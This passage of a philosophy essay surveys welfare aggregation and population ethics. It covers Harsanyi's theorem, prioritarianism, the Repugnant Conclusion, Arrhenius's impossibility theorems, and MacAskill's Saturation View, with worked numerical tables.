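- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences society follows whatever the others want.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three residents are deciding what to build on an empty plot. Priya ranks the library first, then the pool, then the park. Tom ranks the pool first, then the park, then the library. Leila ranks the park first, then the library, then the pool. Two of the three prefer the library to the pool, two prefer the pool to the park, and two prefer the park to the library.

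Giving points for each place avoids the circle but violates independence. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, if three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two voters move C to the bottom, A beats B by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

With comparable utilities the difficulty goes away. Here are some invented numbers that fit the residents' rankings:

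| | Library | Pool | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Leila | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | 11 |

The pool wins because Priya likes it nearly as much as her first choice. Ranking options by total utility can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the comparison between any two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.

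Harsanyi's lotteries give each person a cardinal scale, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds with cardinal scales if there is no way to compare them between people. Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with this because it deals with only one set of preferences at a time. He placed no condition on whether or how the weights change when people's preferences change. A formula of purpose has to rank histories in which people want very different things, so its author has to specify how the weights depend on those preferences.

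### Diamond's lottery

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that the social ranking should obey the expected-utility axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate his point with a kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally, and have waited equally long. Many people think we should toss a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
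|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | First patient gets it | Second patient gets it |
| Just give it to the first patient | First patient gets it | First patient gets it |

The outcome is equally good whichever patient gets the kidney. So the two rows have equally good outcomes however the coin lands, and the axioms imply that tossing the coin is no better than giving the first patient the kidney outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second patient a fair chance.

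Broome replies that we have described the outcomes in too little detail. If the second patient is treated unfairly when nobody gives him a chance, the description should include that unfairness. Suppose the kidney gives whoever gets it 10 units of utility, and unfair treatment lowers the loser's utility by 1. Then total utility is 10 with the coin toss and only 9 with the outright gift, so a utilitarian would toss the coin too.

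I find this plausible as an account of why we want the toss, but it has a cost.

The proof of the theorem assumes that any outcome for one person can occur alongside any outcome for another, with any probability. "Losing a fair toss" can't happen to someone for certain, so the richer descriptions undermine an assumption that the utilitarian needs. And if we may always add something to the description of an outcome to make a preference fit the axioms, the axioms no longer rule out any preferences.

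Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat the chance itself as valuable. A 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney, in which case tossing a coin for it does more good in total than simply giving it to one patient. This approach still adds up individual utilities, but it gives up the standard expected-utility axioms on which Harsanyi based his argument.

### Whether the utilities measure wellbeing

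Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up wellbeing, whereas Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that represent preferences among lotteries. The two must rank a person's options in the same order, but they can differ on how much better one option is than another.

Suppose that an even chance of wellbeing 9 or 1 is as good for Priya as wellbeing 4 for certain. The average of 9 and 1 is 5, so avoiding the risk is worth one unit of expected wellbeing to her. We can then set her utility equal to the square root of her wellbeing, since the square roots of 9 and 1 are 3 and 1, which average 2, the square root of 4. If everyone is like her, Harsanyi's theorem implies that we should add up the square roots of people's wellbeing, which is the priority view.

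Harsanyi never really answered this. He said Sen would have us act as utilitarians while refusing to call utility a measure of welfare, and dismissed this as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". But Greaves thinks Harsanyi was right. In her view, "wellbeing" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so there was no independent scale that Harsanyi's utilities could fail to match.

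Her analogy, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat, is a warehouse where people can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door. If someone says that one box is twice the size of another, they could mean twice the height or twice the volume, and there is no fact about which is right until people agree on a measure. Broome similarly suggests that we can define amounts of wellbeing using what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one lottery is better for someone than another if and only if it gives her more expected wellbeing. Under that definition, Priya's amounts of wellbeing are 3, 2 and 1, not 9, 4 and 1.

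There are other ways to define the amounts. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one state are as good as one year in another, which assumes that a life's value is the sum of its years. Edgeworth counted just perceivable increments of pleasure. Greaves's defence helps much less if someone accepts a unit like Edgeworth's, because they already have an independent scale. They would have to argue that an even chance of 20 increments or none is exactly as good for a person as 10 for certain. Broome himself finds Bernoulli's hypothesis implausible at first sight if we read it as a substantive claim rather than a definition.

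Even so, the theorem connects two questions that people usually treat separately. If we are impartial, how much total wellbeing we should give up for equality depends on how much expected wellbeing a person should give up for safety in their own life. Someone who thinks individuals should be risk-neutral about wellbeing but wants society to favour the worse off has to reject one of the premises.

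### Favouring the worse off

Prioritarians add up *f*(*g*) instead of wellbeing *g* itself, and the more sharply *f* flattens out, the more total wellbeing they will sacrifice to help the worse off. Here are four rules applied to a choice between (9, 1) and (4.5, 4.5):

| Rule | (9, 1) | (4.5, 4.5) | Equal level as good as (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 10 | 9 | 5 each |
| Add square roots | 4 | 4.24 | 4 each |
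| Add natural logarithms | 2.20 | 3.01 | 3 each |
| Maximin | 1 | 4.5 | 1 each |

Only the plain sum ranks (9, 1) higher. The last column shows how strongly each rule favours equality. With square roots, (9, 1) is as good as (4, 4), so making the two people equal is worth losing up to 2 of the 10 units.

The rules that add square roots or logarithms also need a meaningful zero, which the plain sum and maximin don't. If we add 10 to every level, the choice is between (19, 11) and (14.5, 14.5). The plain sum still ranks the unequal pair higher by one unit. But the square roots now add up to about 7.68 for the unequal pair and 7.62 for the equal one, so adding square roots now ranks the unequal pair higher too. Someone who adds square roots has to say what a life at level zero is like, even when nobody's level is close to zero.

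A third argument of Harsanyi's doesn't favour either side. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, discuss it alongside his arguments from lotteries and from the impartial observer. It starts from separability, the principle that which option is better shouldn't depend on people the choice doesn't affect. With some technical assumptions, this implies that social value is a sum with one term for each person. Both the plain sum and the sum of square roots have that form.

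### Equal prospects and equal results

Rules that favour the worse off can conflict with what everyone affected prefers when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Priya and Tom can either each have a wellbeing of 4.5 for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. The toss gives each an expected wellbeing of 5, so both prefer it if they are neutral about risks to their wellbeing.

A prioritarian can take the square roots at two stages. The ex ante approach is to work out each person's expected wellbeing and then add the square roots. The toss scores 2 × √5, or about 4.47, against 4.24 for the certain option, so she tosses the coin, even though she knows she will consider the outcome worse than 4.5 each however the coin lands. The ex post approach is to add the square roots within each outcome and then take the expected value. The toss then scores 4, so she refuses it, even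 though everyone concerned prefers it.

The plain sum avoids this problem because the order of adding across people and averaging over outcomes doesn't matter. The toss gets 10 and the certain option 9 either way. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) harshly describe the dilemma as a choice between irrationality and paternalism for anyone who wants to be more egalitarian than Harsanyi's theorem allows. The dilemma doesn't arise if Priya and Tom themselves dislike risk as much as the prioritarian dislikes inequality, because they would then turn down the toss too.

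Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, choose the ex post approach. They imagine a vaccine that helps most people but will kill a few, and ask whether it would ease our concern about inequality if everyone were equally likely to die from it. They show that on the ex post approach, any rule that gives weight to equality will sometimes go against a unanimous preference, and they accept this. One defence of their view is that Priya and Tom agree only because neither knows who will lose, and once the coin has landed, one of them will wish they had taken the 4.5.

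This defence doesn't help when the two win or lose together. Suppose the coin gives both of them 9 or both of them 1. Neither outcome involves inequality, and both people want the toss, but the ex post sum of square roots is again 4, so the prioritarian still refuses.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes a criterion that treats the two cases differently. For each outcome, we find the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, as in the last column of the table, and then take the expected value of those levels. When one wins and the other loses, the toss is worth 4, so 4.5 for certain is better. When they win or lose together, the toss is worth 5, the average of 9 and 1, so they should take it.

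This criterion violates separability. Suppose only Priya faces a choice, between a level of 4.5 for certain and an even chance of 9 or 1, while Tom's level stays the same whatever she does. If the criterion uses square roots, she should gamble when Tom is at 0 but not when he is at 9. It is hard to see why his level should matter to her decision.

### The separateness of persons

Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat society like a single person comes from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The complaint applies readily to the impartial observer, who treats being Priya and being Tom as two things that might happen to her. Her chance of a good life as Priya makes up for the risk of a bad one as Tom, but the real Tom has no chance of being Priya.

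Utilitarians can reply that the proof with the coin tosses doesn't use the observer. Its premises concern only what is better for each person separately and how society should deal with risk. They can also point out that almost every rule imposes losses without compensation. Moving from (9, 1) to (4.5, 4.5) takes 4.5 units from the better-off person without compensating her, yet most of Rawls's followers would approve of the move.

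The objection is stronger when many small gains outweigh one large loss. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a worker called Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station during a football match and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. If his pain counts for 1,000 units and each viewer would lose 0.01, maximising the sum means leaving him there when there are more than 100,000 viewers. A prioritarian would give Jones's pain more weight, but would still leave him there if there were enough viewers.

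The best utilitarian reply is that people already accept a small risk of an accident when they drive to a friend's house to watch a match. If each of a million viewers faces a one-in-a-million chance of being in Jones's place, the expected loss to each is 0.001 units and the gain is 0.01, so a policy of never interrupting matches would be better for everyone in advance. But this doesn't help Jones, who is already under the equipment. Someone who accepts the policy but would still rescue him thinks that harm to a known victim is worse than harm to a random one. This is essentially Diamond's view of the kidney, and it requires giving up the same premise.

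### The utility monster

Nozick introduced the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose the monster gets 10 units of wellbeing from every loaf of bread, however many it has eaten, and a man gets 1 unit per loaf. If they have 100 loaves to share, the unweighted sum of their wellbeing is highest when the monster eats them all.

Favouring the worse off helps the man less than one might expect. If we add the square roots of their wellbeing, the monster still gets about 91 loaves and has a hundred times the man's wellbeing. If we add logarithms, they get 50 loaves each. Only maximin gives the man most of the bread, leaving the monster with about 9 loaves.

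A utilitarian can say that we already accept the principle in more ordinary cases. If one patient is in agony and another has a mild headache, we give the morphine to the patient in agony, who will gain more from it. But she is also the worse off of the two, whereas the monster has the best claim to the next loaf even when it is much better off than the man. The utilitarian can add that real people benefit less and less from extra bread and, as Harsanyi argued, that we have no reason to think their capacities differ so widely. Monsters are therefore unlikely among humans, but a formula that ranks every possible history has to rank the ones that contain them.

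Parfit questioned whether we can imagine such a creature. Its life would have to be millions of times as good as ours, and we have no idea what that would be like, so our reaction to the example may not be worth much. He thought large numbers of people were easier to imagine. A vast crowd whose lives are barely worth living could have as much total wellbeing as the monster, so adding up wellbeing would rank the crowd just as far above a small population of very happy people. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover that comparison, because he assumed the same people exist in every outcome.

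## Comparing whole populations with the total view and the Saturation View

When a choice affects how many people exist, the sum of their wellbeing and the average can give different rankings. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum, so one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing altogether, even if each person in it has very little.

Suppose ten billion people live at level 100, where a life at level 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Their total is one trillion. More than a trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, would have a greater total. For any happy population, a large enough population with barely good lives has a greater total. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. His original wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), describes a happy population of at least ten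 billion. He imagined that people in the larger population would have little to enjoy except muzak and potatoes.

The total view can rank the larger population above the happy one even if the larger one also includes ten billion people in torment at level −100. This requires just over two trillion barely good lives, instead of one trillion. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Favouring the worse off makes the problem harder to avoid. If we add the square roots of people's wellbeing levels, each happy person counts for 10 and each person at level 1 still counts for 1, so a hundred billion barely good lives match the happy population. According to *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius and Andersson 2022), the problem extends to every moral theory on which wellbeing matters at least when other things are equal.

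### Averages and critical levels

The average view ranks populations by wellbeing per person. Critical-level views keep the sum but first subtract a fixed amount *c* from each person's wellbeing:

*G* = (*g*₁ − *c*) + (*g*₂ − *c*) + (*g*₃ − *c*) + …

Adding someone then improves the outcome only if her welfare is above *c*. The table applies the three formulas to populations from Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), with the critical level *c* set to 5.

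| Population | Wellbeing | Total | Average | Critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 | 95 million |
| A+ | 1 million at 101, 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 | −300 million |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 | −200 million |

The total view ranks Z first, and the other two rank A first. On those two, Z will never overtake A, however many people we add to it at level 3.

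But the average view has strange implications about misery. If a million people live at −100, creating another million at −98 raises the average to −99, so it counts as an improvement. On this view, it can also be better to create tormented people than happy ones. Adding 1,000 people at −100 to population A lowers the average to about 99.8, while adding a million people at 90 lowers it to 95. Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

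Critical-level views imply it too. With a critical level of 5, adding a million people at 3 makes things worse by 2 million, but adding 10,000 people at −100 makes them worse by only 1.05 million. These views also imply a milder version of the Repugnant Conclusion, since lives at level 6 add 1 unit each and more than 95 million of them outrank population A. Raising the critical level *c* means the lives in the larger population must be better, but it also makes creating people with fairly good lives count as a loss.

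The two views may be closer in practice than they look. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) showed that when the population unaffected by our choices is large enough, many non-additive formulas rank our options in nearly the same way as additive ones. If ten billion unaffected people have an average of 5, adding one person at 6 raises the average by about a ten-billionth, and adding one at 4 lowers it by the same amount. The average view then behaves like a critical-level view with *c* = 5.

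*Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists other ways to avoid the conclusion, such as giving each extra person less value than the last or denying that "better than" is transitive, and says that these also have counterintuitive consequences.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit also reached the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming that we should add up wellbeing. He started with a happy population and added people whose lives were worth living, without affecting anyone else. Huemer's version makes the original people slightly better off as well, which avoids some objections:

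1. A+ is better than A, because the original million gain a unit each and everybody else has a life worth living.
2. Z is better than A+, because the same people have a higher total, a higher average and more equality.
3. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

We can repeat this with other numbers, so for any happy population, there is a better one whose members have barely good lives. This is the Mere Addition Paradox. To reject the conclusion, we have to reject one of the three steps, and all of them are hard to give up.

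The average and critical-level views reject the first step. Huemer points out that everyone who would exist in either population has a self-interested reason to prefer A+. Even if we ignore people who exist in only one of the outcomes, as some philosophers think we should, A+ is better for the original million. Rejecting the second step seems to require thinking that equality is bad. Parfit later suggested another reason to reject it, which is that losing the best things in life could be a change for the worse even if it brought a large net benefit. Someone who rejected the third, and preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she started with.

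### Arrhenius's theorems

Arrhenius asked which principles an axiology can satisfy together, to test whether the paradox depends on one particular sequence of populations. His theorem from 2000, quoted in Hyde's *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X*, shows that no ranking based on wellbeing alone can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while satisfying both the principle behind the second step above and two principles about dominance and addition.

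His sixth theorem, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), uses weaker conditions. Roughly, they are:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: raising some number of people from barely good lives to excellent ones is worth making one other person slightly worse off, whatever that person's level.
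- Non-Elitism: making one of the best-off people slightly worse off is worth it if enough worse-off people rise almost to her level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some amount of misery that is never better to add than people with lives worth living, however many of them there are.
- Weak Quality Addition: for any existing population, some group with excellent lives is at least as good to add as some group in terrible misery plus any number of people with barely good lives.

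Arrhenius proved that no axiology satisfies all five conditions. The total view violates Weak Quality Addition, because enough barely good lives outweigh any misery. The average and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism.

The proof combines many small changes, each acceptable under one of the conditions, into one large change that another condition forbids. It assumes that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of wellbeing. Someone who shares Mill's view of higher pleasures could deny this and say that no number of slight improvements turns a life of muzak and potatoes into an excellent life. But one can build similar theorems from small changes in the probability of an excellent life, so denying the assumption probably doesn't avoid the problem completely.

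Others reject one of the conditions. Knutsson does not accept General Non-Extreme Priority because he thinks it would be immoral to improve lives that are already good at the expense of someone whose life is bad. The theorems show that the conditions conflict, but not which one to give up.

### Accepting the conclusion

Philosophers including John Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg conclude that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer's list of supporters also includes Broome and Ng. Tännsjö argues that even privileged lives are not far above neutral once we count everything in them, so the people in Z might live much as we do.

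Huemer offers two explanations for why the conclusion seems wrong. When we compare A with Z, we tend to imagine living in each, and most of us would rather live in A. That comparison leaves out the 99 million people who exist only in Z. We are also bad at imagining large numbers. A billion happy people and a trillion feel much the same, so we don't notice how much good the larger population contains.

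These explanations weaken the intuition but don't remove it. Someone could fully understand that a trillion is a thousand times a billion and still think no amount of muzak makes up for losing all music worth hearing. But each of the alternatives above conflicts with some intuition that seems at least as strong.

In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), twenty-nine researchers agreed that a theory of population ethics can be acceptable even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. According to a summary of their statement, some of them think the conclusion is true, while others are unsure or think it makes no sense. MacAskill and Tarsney both signed the statement and later developed a theory that avoids the conclusion.

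### The monoculture problem

MacAskill set out this theory in April 2026 in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a first draft of a paper that he and Tarsney plan to publish together. It starts from a problem that affects nearly every formula discussed so far. Suppose one world contains a sailor at level 8, a poet at 9 and a botanist at 10. Two common principles imply that three identical botanists would be better:

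1. By Pareto, the world is better if the sailor and the poet rise to level 10 and the botanist stays where she is.
2. By Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level. So a sailor, a poet and a botanist at level 10 are exactly as good as three identical botanists at level 10.
3. Therefore, three identical botanists are better than the original three people.

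The same argument works for a trillion people. Under most formulas, a civilisation with fixed resources does best by finding whatever kind of life produces the most wellbeing per unit of resource and making as many copies of it as possible. MacAskill thinks this could become a real choice if digital minds are possible, because people could copy them exactly. Critics of such a future often describe it as "tiling the universe with hedonium".

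A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the copies would be living in an experience machine. If everyone is a duplicate of the botanist, the sailor she thinks she married doesn't exist. This gives desire and objective list theorists good reason to doubt that the copies are so well off, but it doesn't help hedonists, since the copies feel the same either way. Another reader suggested that several kinds of life might be equally best. Most formulas would then permit some variety, but they still wouldn't rank it above uniformity.

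MacAskill argues that variety is good in itself. If you could live for a very long time, you probably wouldn't choose to repeat your best moment over and over, even if you were guaranteed never to get bored. He also thinks that Michelangelo's *David* is more valuable than its thousandth replica, and that something similar may be true of experiences.

One could reply that variety only seems valuable in itself because it usually helps us learn and keeps us interested. It may also be a sensible hedge while we don't know what is good. MacAskill accepts that variety has these uses but still finds the uniform world worse. Several readers said they don't share this intuition, and he concedes that the theory probably won't do much to persuade them.

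### How the Saturation View values a world

The Saturation View gives each value-bearer a type as well as a level of wellbeing. If the value-bearers are experiences, as MacAskill prefers, an experience's type is what it is like, for example whether it is awe or affection and how complex it is. The types form a landscape in which similar ones are close together. We then calculate a world's value in four steps.

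The first is to find the intensity at each point *s* of the landscape. An experience contributes most to its own type and less to similar ones. For good experiences, where *t* is an experience's type and *u* its wellbeing:

*I*⁺(*s*) = Σ *u* × κ(*d*(*t*, *s*) / *R*(*u*))

Here *d* is the distance between two types and *R* is the experience's reach, which can be greater for better experiences. The function κ is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 at distance *R*.

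Next, a saturation function φ converts intensity into illumination. It flattens out as it rises from 0 towards 1. MacAskill compares this to shining lamps on a colour wheel, where the first lamps pointed at red brighten it a great deal and later ones add less.

The third step is to multiply the illumination at each point by the cap density *C*(*s*), which is how much value that point can provide when fully lit. Finally, we add up the results over the whole landscape and subtract the same calculation for bad experiences:

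*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) *d*μ − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) *d*μ

The measure μ gives the size of each region of the landscape. The flattening curve resembles the priority view's, but applies to kinds of experience instead of people. A tenth experience of awe adds less than the first, even if ten different people each have one.

By default, MacAskill assumes φ is almost a straight line until there are a great many similar experiences, so on the Saturation View a second copy of a blissful experience is worth almost as much as the first.

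### A landscape with nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the view with a simplified landscape of nine cells in a square. The eight outer cells are for experiences with wellbeing of at least 0.01 or at most −0.01, and the central cell is for everything nearer to zero. Each experience of an outer type divides its wellbeing equally among its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A corner type therefore affects four cells, and a type in the middle of an edge affects six. Experiences of the central type affect only their own cell. Every cell has the same cap, and the saturation function is:

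φ(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1)

So an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5, and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

Suppose a population has two red experiences with wellbeing 3 and 5, a purple one with 6 and a turquoise one with −4. Red is in the top left corner, purple is next to it and turquoise is in the bottom right corner. Red has a total of 8, so it adds 2 to each of four cells. Purple adds 1 to each of six cells, including all four that red reaches. Turquoise adds a negative intensity of 1 to each of four cells. The table shows the positive intensity in each cell, followed by the negative.

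| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Red: 3, 0 | Purple: 3, 0 | 3rd cell: 1, 0 |
| Centre | 3, 0 | Low-wellbeing type: 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | Turquoise: 0, 1 |

Four cells have a positive intensity of 3, two have 1, and four have a negative intensity of 1. The value of the world is:

*V* = 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 2

The total view would give it 3 + 5 + 6 − 4, or 10.

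A world with only purple experiences can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many experiences it contains. Spreading the same wellbeing evenly over the eight outer types lights all nine cells, and the value approaches 9.

| Total wellbeing | All purple | Eight outer types equally |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| 6,000 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

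Under this formula, the varied world with 60 units is better than the purple one with 6,000, so a civilisation following it would give up a great deal of wellbeing for variety. In the full theory there might be trillions of trillions of types, each covering only a tiny area. MacAskill infers that even a joyful and diverse future would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if everyone in it were recognisably human.

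### Small chances of enormous value

Risk also raises a problem for the total view. If we maximise expected value, a certain 60 units of wellbeing is worse than a one-in-a-billion chance of 100 billion units, which has an expected value of 100. A large enough prize makes the gamble better, however good the certain outcome is and however small the chance. This implication is called fanaticism, and many people find it hard to accept.

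On the Saturation View, no prize is large enough to make up for a very small chance of winning it. In the nine-cell landscape, 60 units spread over the outer types have a value of 7.71, and no world has a value above 9. A gamble with probability *p* of a wonderful world and otherwise nothing is worth at most 9*p*, so it can't beat getting the 60 units for certain unless *p* is above about 86%.

The best argument for fanaticism uses a series of gambles that each look reasonable. Most people would accept a 0.1% risk of ending up with nothing in return for ten times as much wellbeing. But after accepting 50,000 such offers, their chance of getting anything would be about two in 10²². With 60 units spread over the outer types, the Saturation View implies that one should accept the first three offers and reject the fourth. The added risk lowers expected value by about 0.009 each time, while the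 successive gains are roughly 1.14, 0.13, 0.014 and 0.0014. The gains shrink because each offer leaves less value to add.

Avoiding fanaticism depends on the ceiling, which a preference for variety doesn't require. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that a logarithm also flattens out but has no upper limit. With a logarithm, each extra copy would still add less than the one before, but large enough prizes would bring fanaticism back. Forethought's draft justifies the ceiling by saying that there is only so much of the landscape to illuminate, which assumes that each point has a limit and that the limits add up to a finite total.

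### Infinite populations

On the total view, infinitely many people at wellbeing level 2 are no better than infinitely many at level 1, as with endless histories. If infinitely many others have bad lives, the total is undefined. If the universe already contains infinite wellbeing, ending a famine doesn't increase the total.

Ord has proposed using hyperreal numbers, which include different sizes of infinity, so that a finite improvement changes an infinite total. But the hyperreal total can depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice and on the order in which we add people up. In MacAskill's example, successive generations have wellbeing 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, so the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. The hyperreal total is then either enormously positive or enormously negative, depending on the mathematical choice.

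The Saturation View gives every world a finite value. If there are infinitely many purple experiences, six cells are fully lit and the value is 6. A few good experiences in the other three cells would still improve the world, so some actions still matter even when there are infinitely many experiences.

However, the simplest version doesn't solve the problem MacAskill begins with. If infinitely many people at level 2 have experiences of every type, the whole landscape is fully lit, and the same is true at level 1, so both worlds have a value of 9. Nothing anyone did in either world would change its value, and MacAskill says we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards using hyperreal numbers for intensity, so that extra wellbeing always adds at least an infinitesimal amount. The level 2 world is then better, but only infinitesimally, even though everyone in it has twice the wellbeing.

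### Low-welfare confinement

The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the best possible world of barely good experiences is worth less than the best world of better ones. MacAskill calls this assumption low-welfare confinement. In the nine-cell landscape, barely good experiences can light only the central cell, so any number of them is worth less than 1, while the varied world with 60 units is worth 7.71.

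This also blocks the Mere Addition Paradox. Adding barely good experiences to a happy world can improve it. But then levelling everyone down to a barely good life would remove most of the types, so the step towards equality no longer has to be an improvement. MacAskill replaces Pareto and the paradox's other principles with versions that apply only when the types stay the same.

Without confinement, the Repugnant Conclusion returns. Suppose experiences of the eight outer types could also have wellbeing of 0.001 and still reach as far. Six million such experiences, spread evenly, would have a total wellbeing of 6,000 and a value of 8.98, more than the 8.85 of a world with 600 units of wellbeing in much better experiences.

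MacAskill's first defence is that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, can't be barely good in the way a bicycle ride can. This is plausible, but it is harder to show that there aren't just as many kinds of mild pleasure. His second defence is that types and distances are meant to capture the variety worth having, and our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence that barely good experiences have little of it.

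Confinement is less plausible for whole lives. A life could contain ecstasies and agonies of every kind that almost cancel out, making it both extremely varied and barely worth living. This is one reason MacAskill prefers to count experiences. But if we count experiences, enough of these "rollercoaster" lives can outrank a population of excellent ones. He accepts this and says it doesn't seem repugnant to him.

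Even with confinement, the view doesn't avoid the conclusion for every population. It implies only that some happy population is better than any number of barely good lives. If φ is nearly a straight line until there are vast numbers of similar experiences, the value of an ordinary-sized population is roughly its total wellbeing. The view would therefore probably rank Huemer's Z above his A, as the total view does. A reader commenting on *The Saturation View: some responses* (2026), MacAskill's reply to his critics, made a similar point with 10²⁰ barely good but distinct lives and ten million excellent ones.

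Arrhenius's theorems still apply, so the Saturation View must violate some of his conditions. It violates Egalitarian Dominance when the better-off population is too uniform. The table in *Reconstructing Arrhenius* shows that all six theorems use that condition, so this violation is enough to make the view consistent with each of them. But the view also violates General Non-Extreme Priority, even when variety stays the same. Near the ceiling, raising any fixed number of people to excellent lives adds little value, so it may not make up for a slight loss to somebody in misery.

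### Egyptians and aliens

The total view is separable, which means that people unaffected by a choice never change how the view ranks the options. On the average view, they can. Suppose everyone who has ever lived had an average wellbeing of 5. The average view then says that adding a child at level 6 would improve the world. But if archaeologists found that ancient Egyptians were happier than we thought, so that the average was 7, adding the same child would make the world worse. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears argue that adding up the averages of separate generations doesn't solve the problem, because the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant.

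The Saturation View isn't separable either. In an empty version of the nine-cell world, a purple experience with wellbeing 6 is worth 3 and a turquoise one with wellbeing 4 is worth 2, so we should create the purple one. But if distant aliens already have 60 units of purple wellbeing, another 6 adds only about 0.05, while the turquoise experience adds about 1.02. We should then create the turquoise one, even though we may never learn that the aliens exist.

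MacAskill answers that anyone who values variety has to accept some dependence of this kind, since whether something adds variety depends on what else there is. He also thinks the effect would be rare. If each experience lights only a tiny part of the landscape, most small populations don't overlap, and their values simply add up. He suggests the saturation function:

φ(*x*) = *x* / (1 + *x*^*k*)^(1/*k*)

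With *k* = 10, this is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when illumination is halfway to its limit. So the total view would be nearly right in ordinary cases, much as Newton's physics is nearly right at ordinary speeds.

This makes the Saturation View easier to accept as a guide to everyday choices. But the case against the total view also relies on enormous populations, so if our intuitions about a trillion trillion people count against the total view, they count against the Saturation View too.

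### Better for nobody

Elliott Thornley, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, said the uniform world seemed to him obviously better. Changing it into the varied world would make some people's lives worse without making anyone's better. We could tell them that the universe is now more varied, but none of them benefits from that.

In his responses, MacAskill says that the value of variety was never supposed to be a benefit to anyone. A strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in art or nature apart from people's wellbeing. He adds that choosing a varied life over repeating your best moment makes some of your moments less good than they could have been, but makes your life as a whole better. He thinks the same can be true of everyone's lives together, if the boundaries between people don't matter morally.

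A later essay, *The Reified Referent*, develops Thornley's objection with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never know about each other. In the first world, one person gets a foot massage and the other gets a wonderful meal. In the second, both get the meal. The massage is just as good as the meal, so neither person has any reason to prefer either world, but the first is better according to the Saturation View. The essay argues that this makes sense only if we imagine an observer who looks into both rooms and enjoys the variety.

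The total view may seem to need an imaginary observer too, because nobody experiences the sum of everyone's wellbeing. According to the essay, adding wellbeing is like counting votes, whereas valuing variety gives the observer a vote. Commenters objected that choosing to add is already a choice about how to combine the votes. They are right, but the sealed rooms still show a difference between the views. Supporters of the total view can use Harsanyi's argument, at least for a fixed population, but supporters of the Saturation View can't, because their view violates Pareto indifference, one of his premises.

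MacAskill's comparison with a single life doesn't fully answer Thornley. Someone who chooses a varied life experiences all of it, but nobody gets both the massage and the meal. This is Rawls's objection about the separateness of persons again, and it seems stronger here because the utilitarian could appeal to the coin-toss proof, whereas MacAskill's reply depends on treating everyone as parts of one life.

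### Unequal gains

A commenter called Vitalik worried that the Saturation View could favour inequality. In a world where a billion people have similar, fairly good lives, the view might imply that any spare resources should go to one person to create the first wealthy tycoon, because that kind of life doesn't exist yet.

MacAskill concedes that this can happen. But wellbeing isn't part of a type, so making someone richer and happier doesn't add variety unless it also changes what their life is like. If the types stay the same, inequality is never good on his view, and it is bad on versions that give extra weight to the worse off. He compares the cases where the types differ to preferring an unequal world with great art to an equal one without any.

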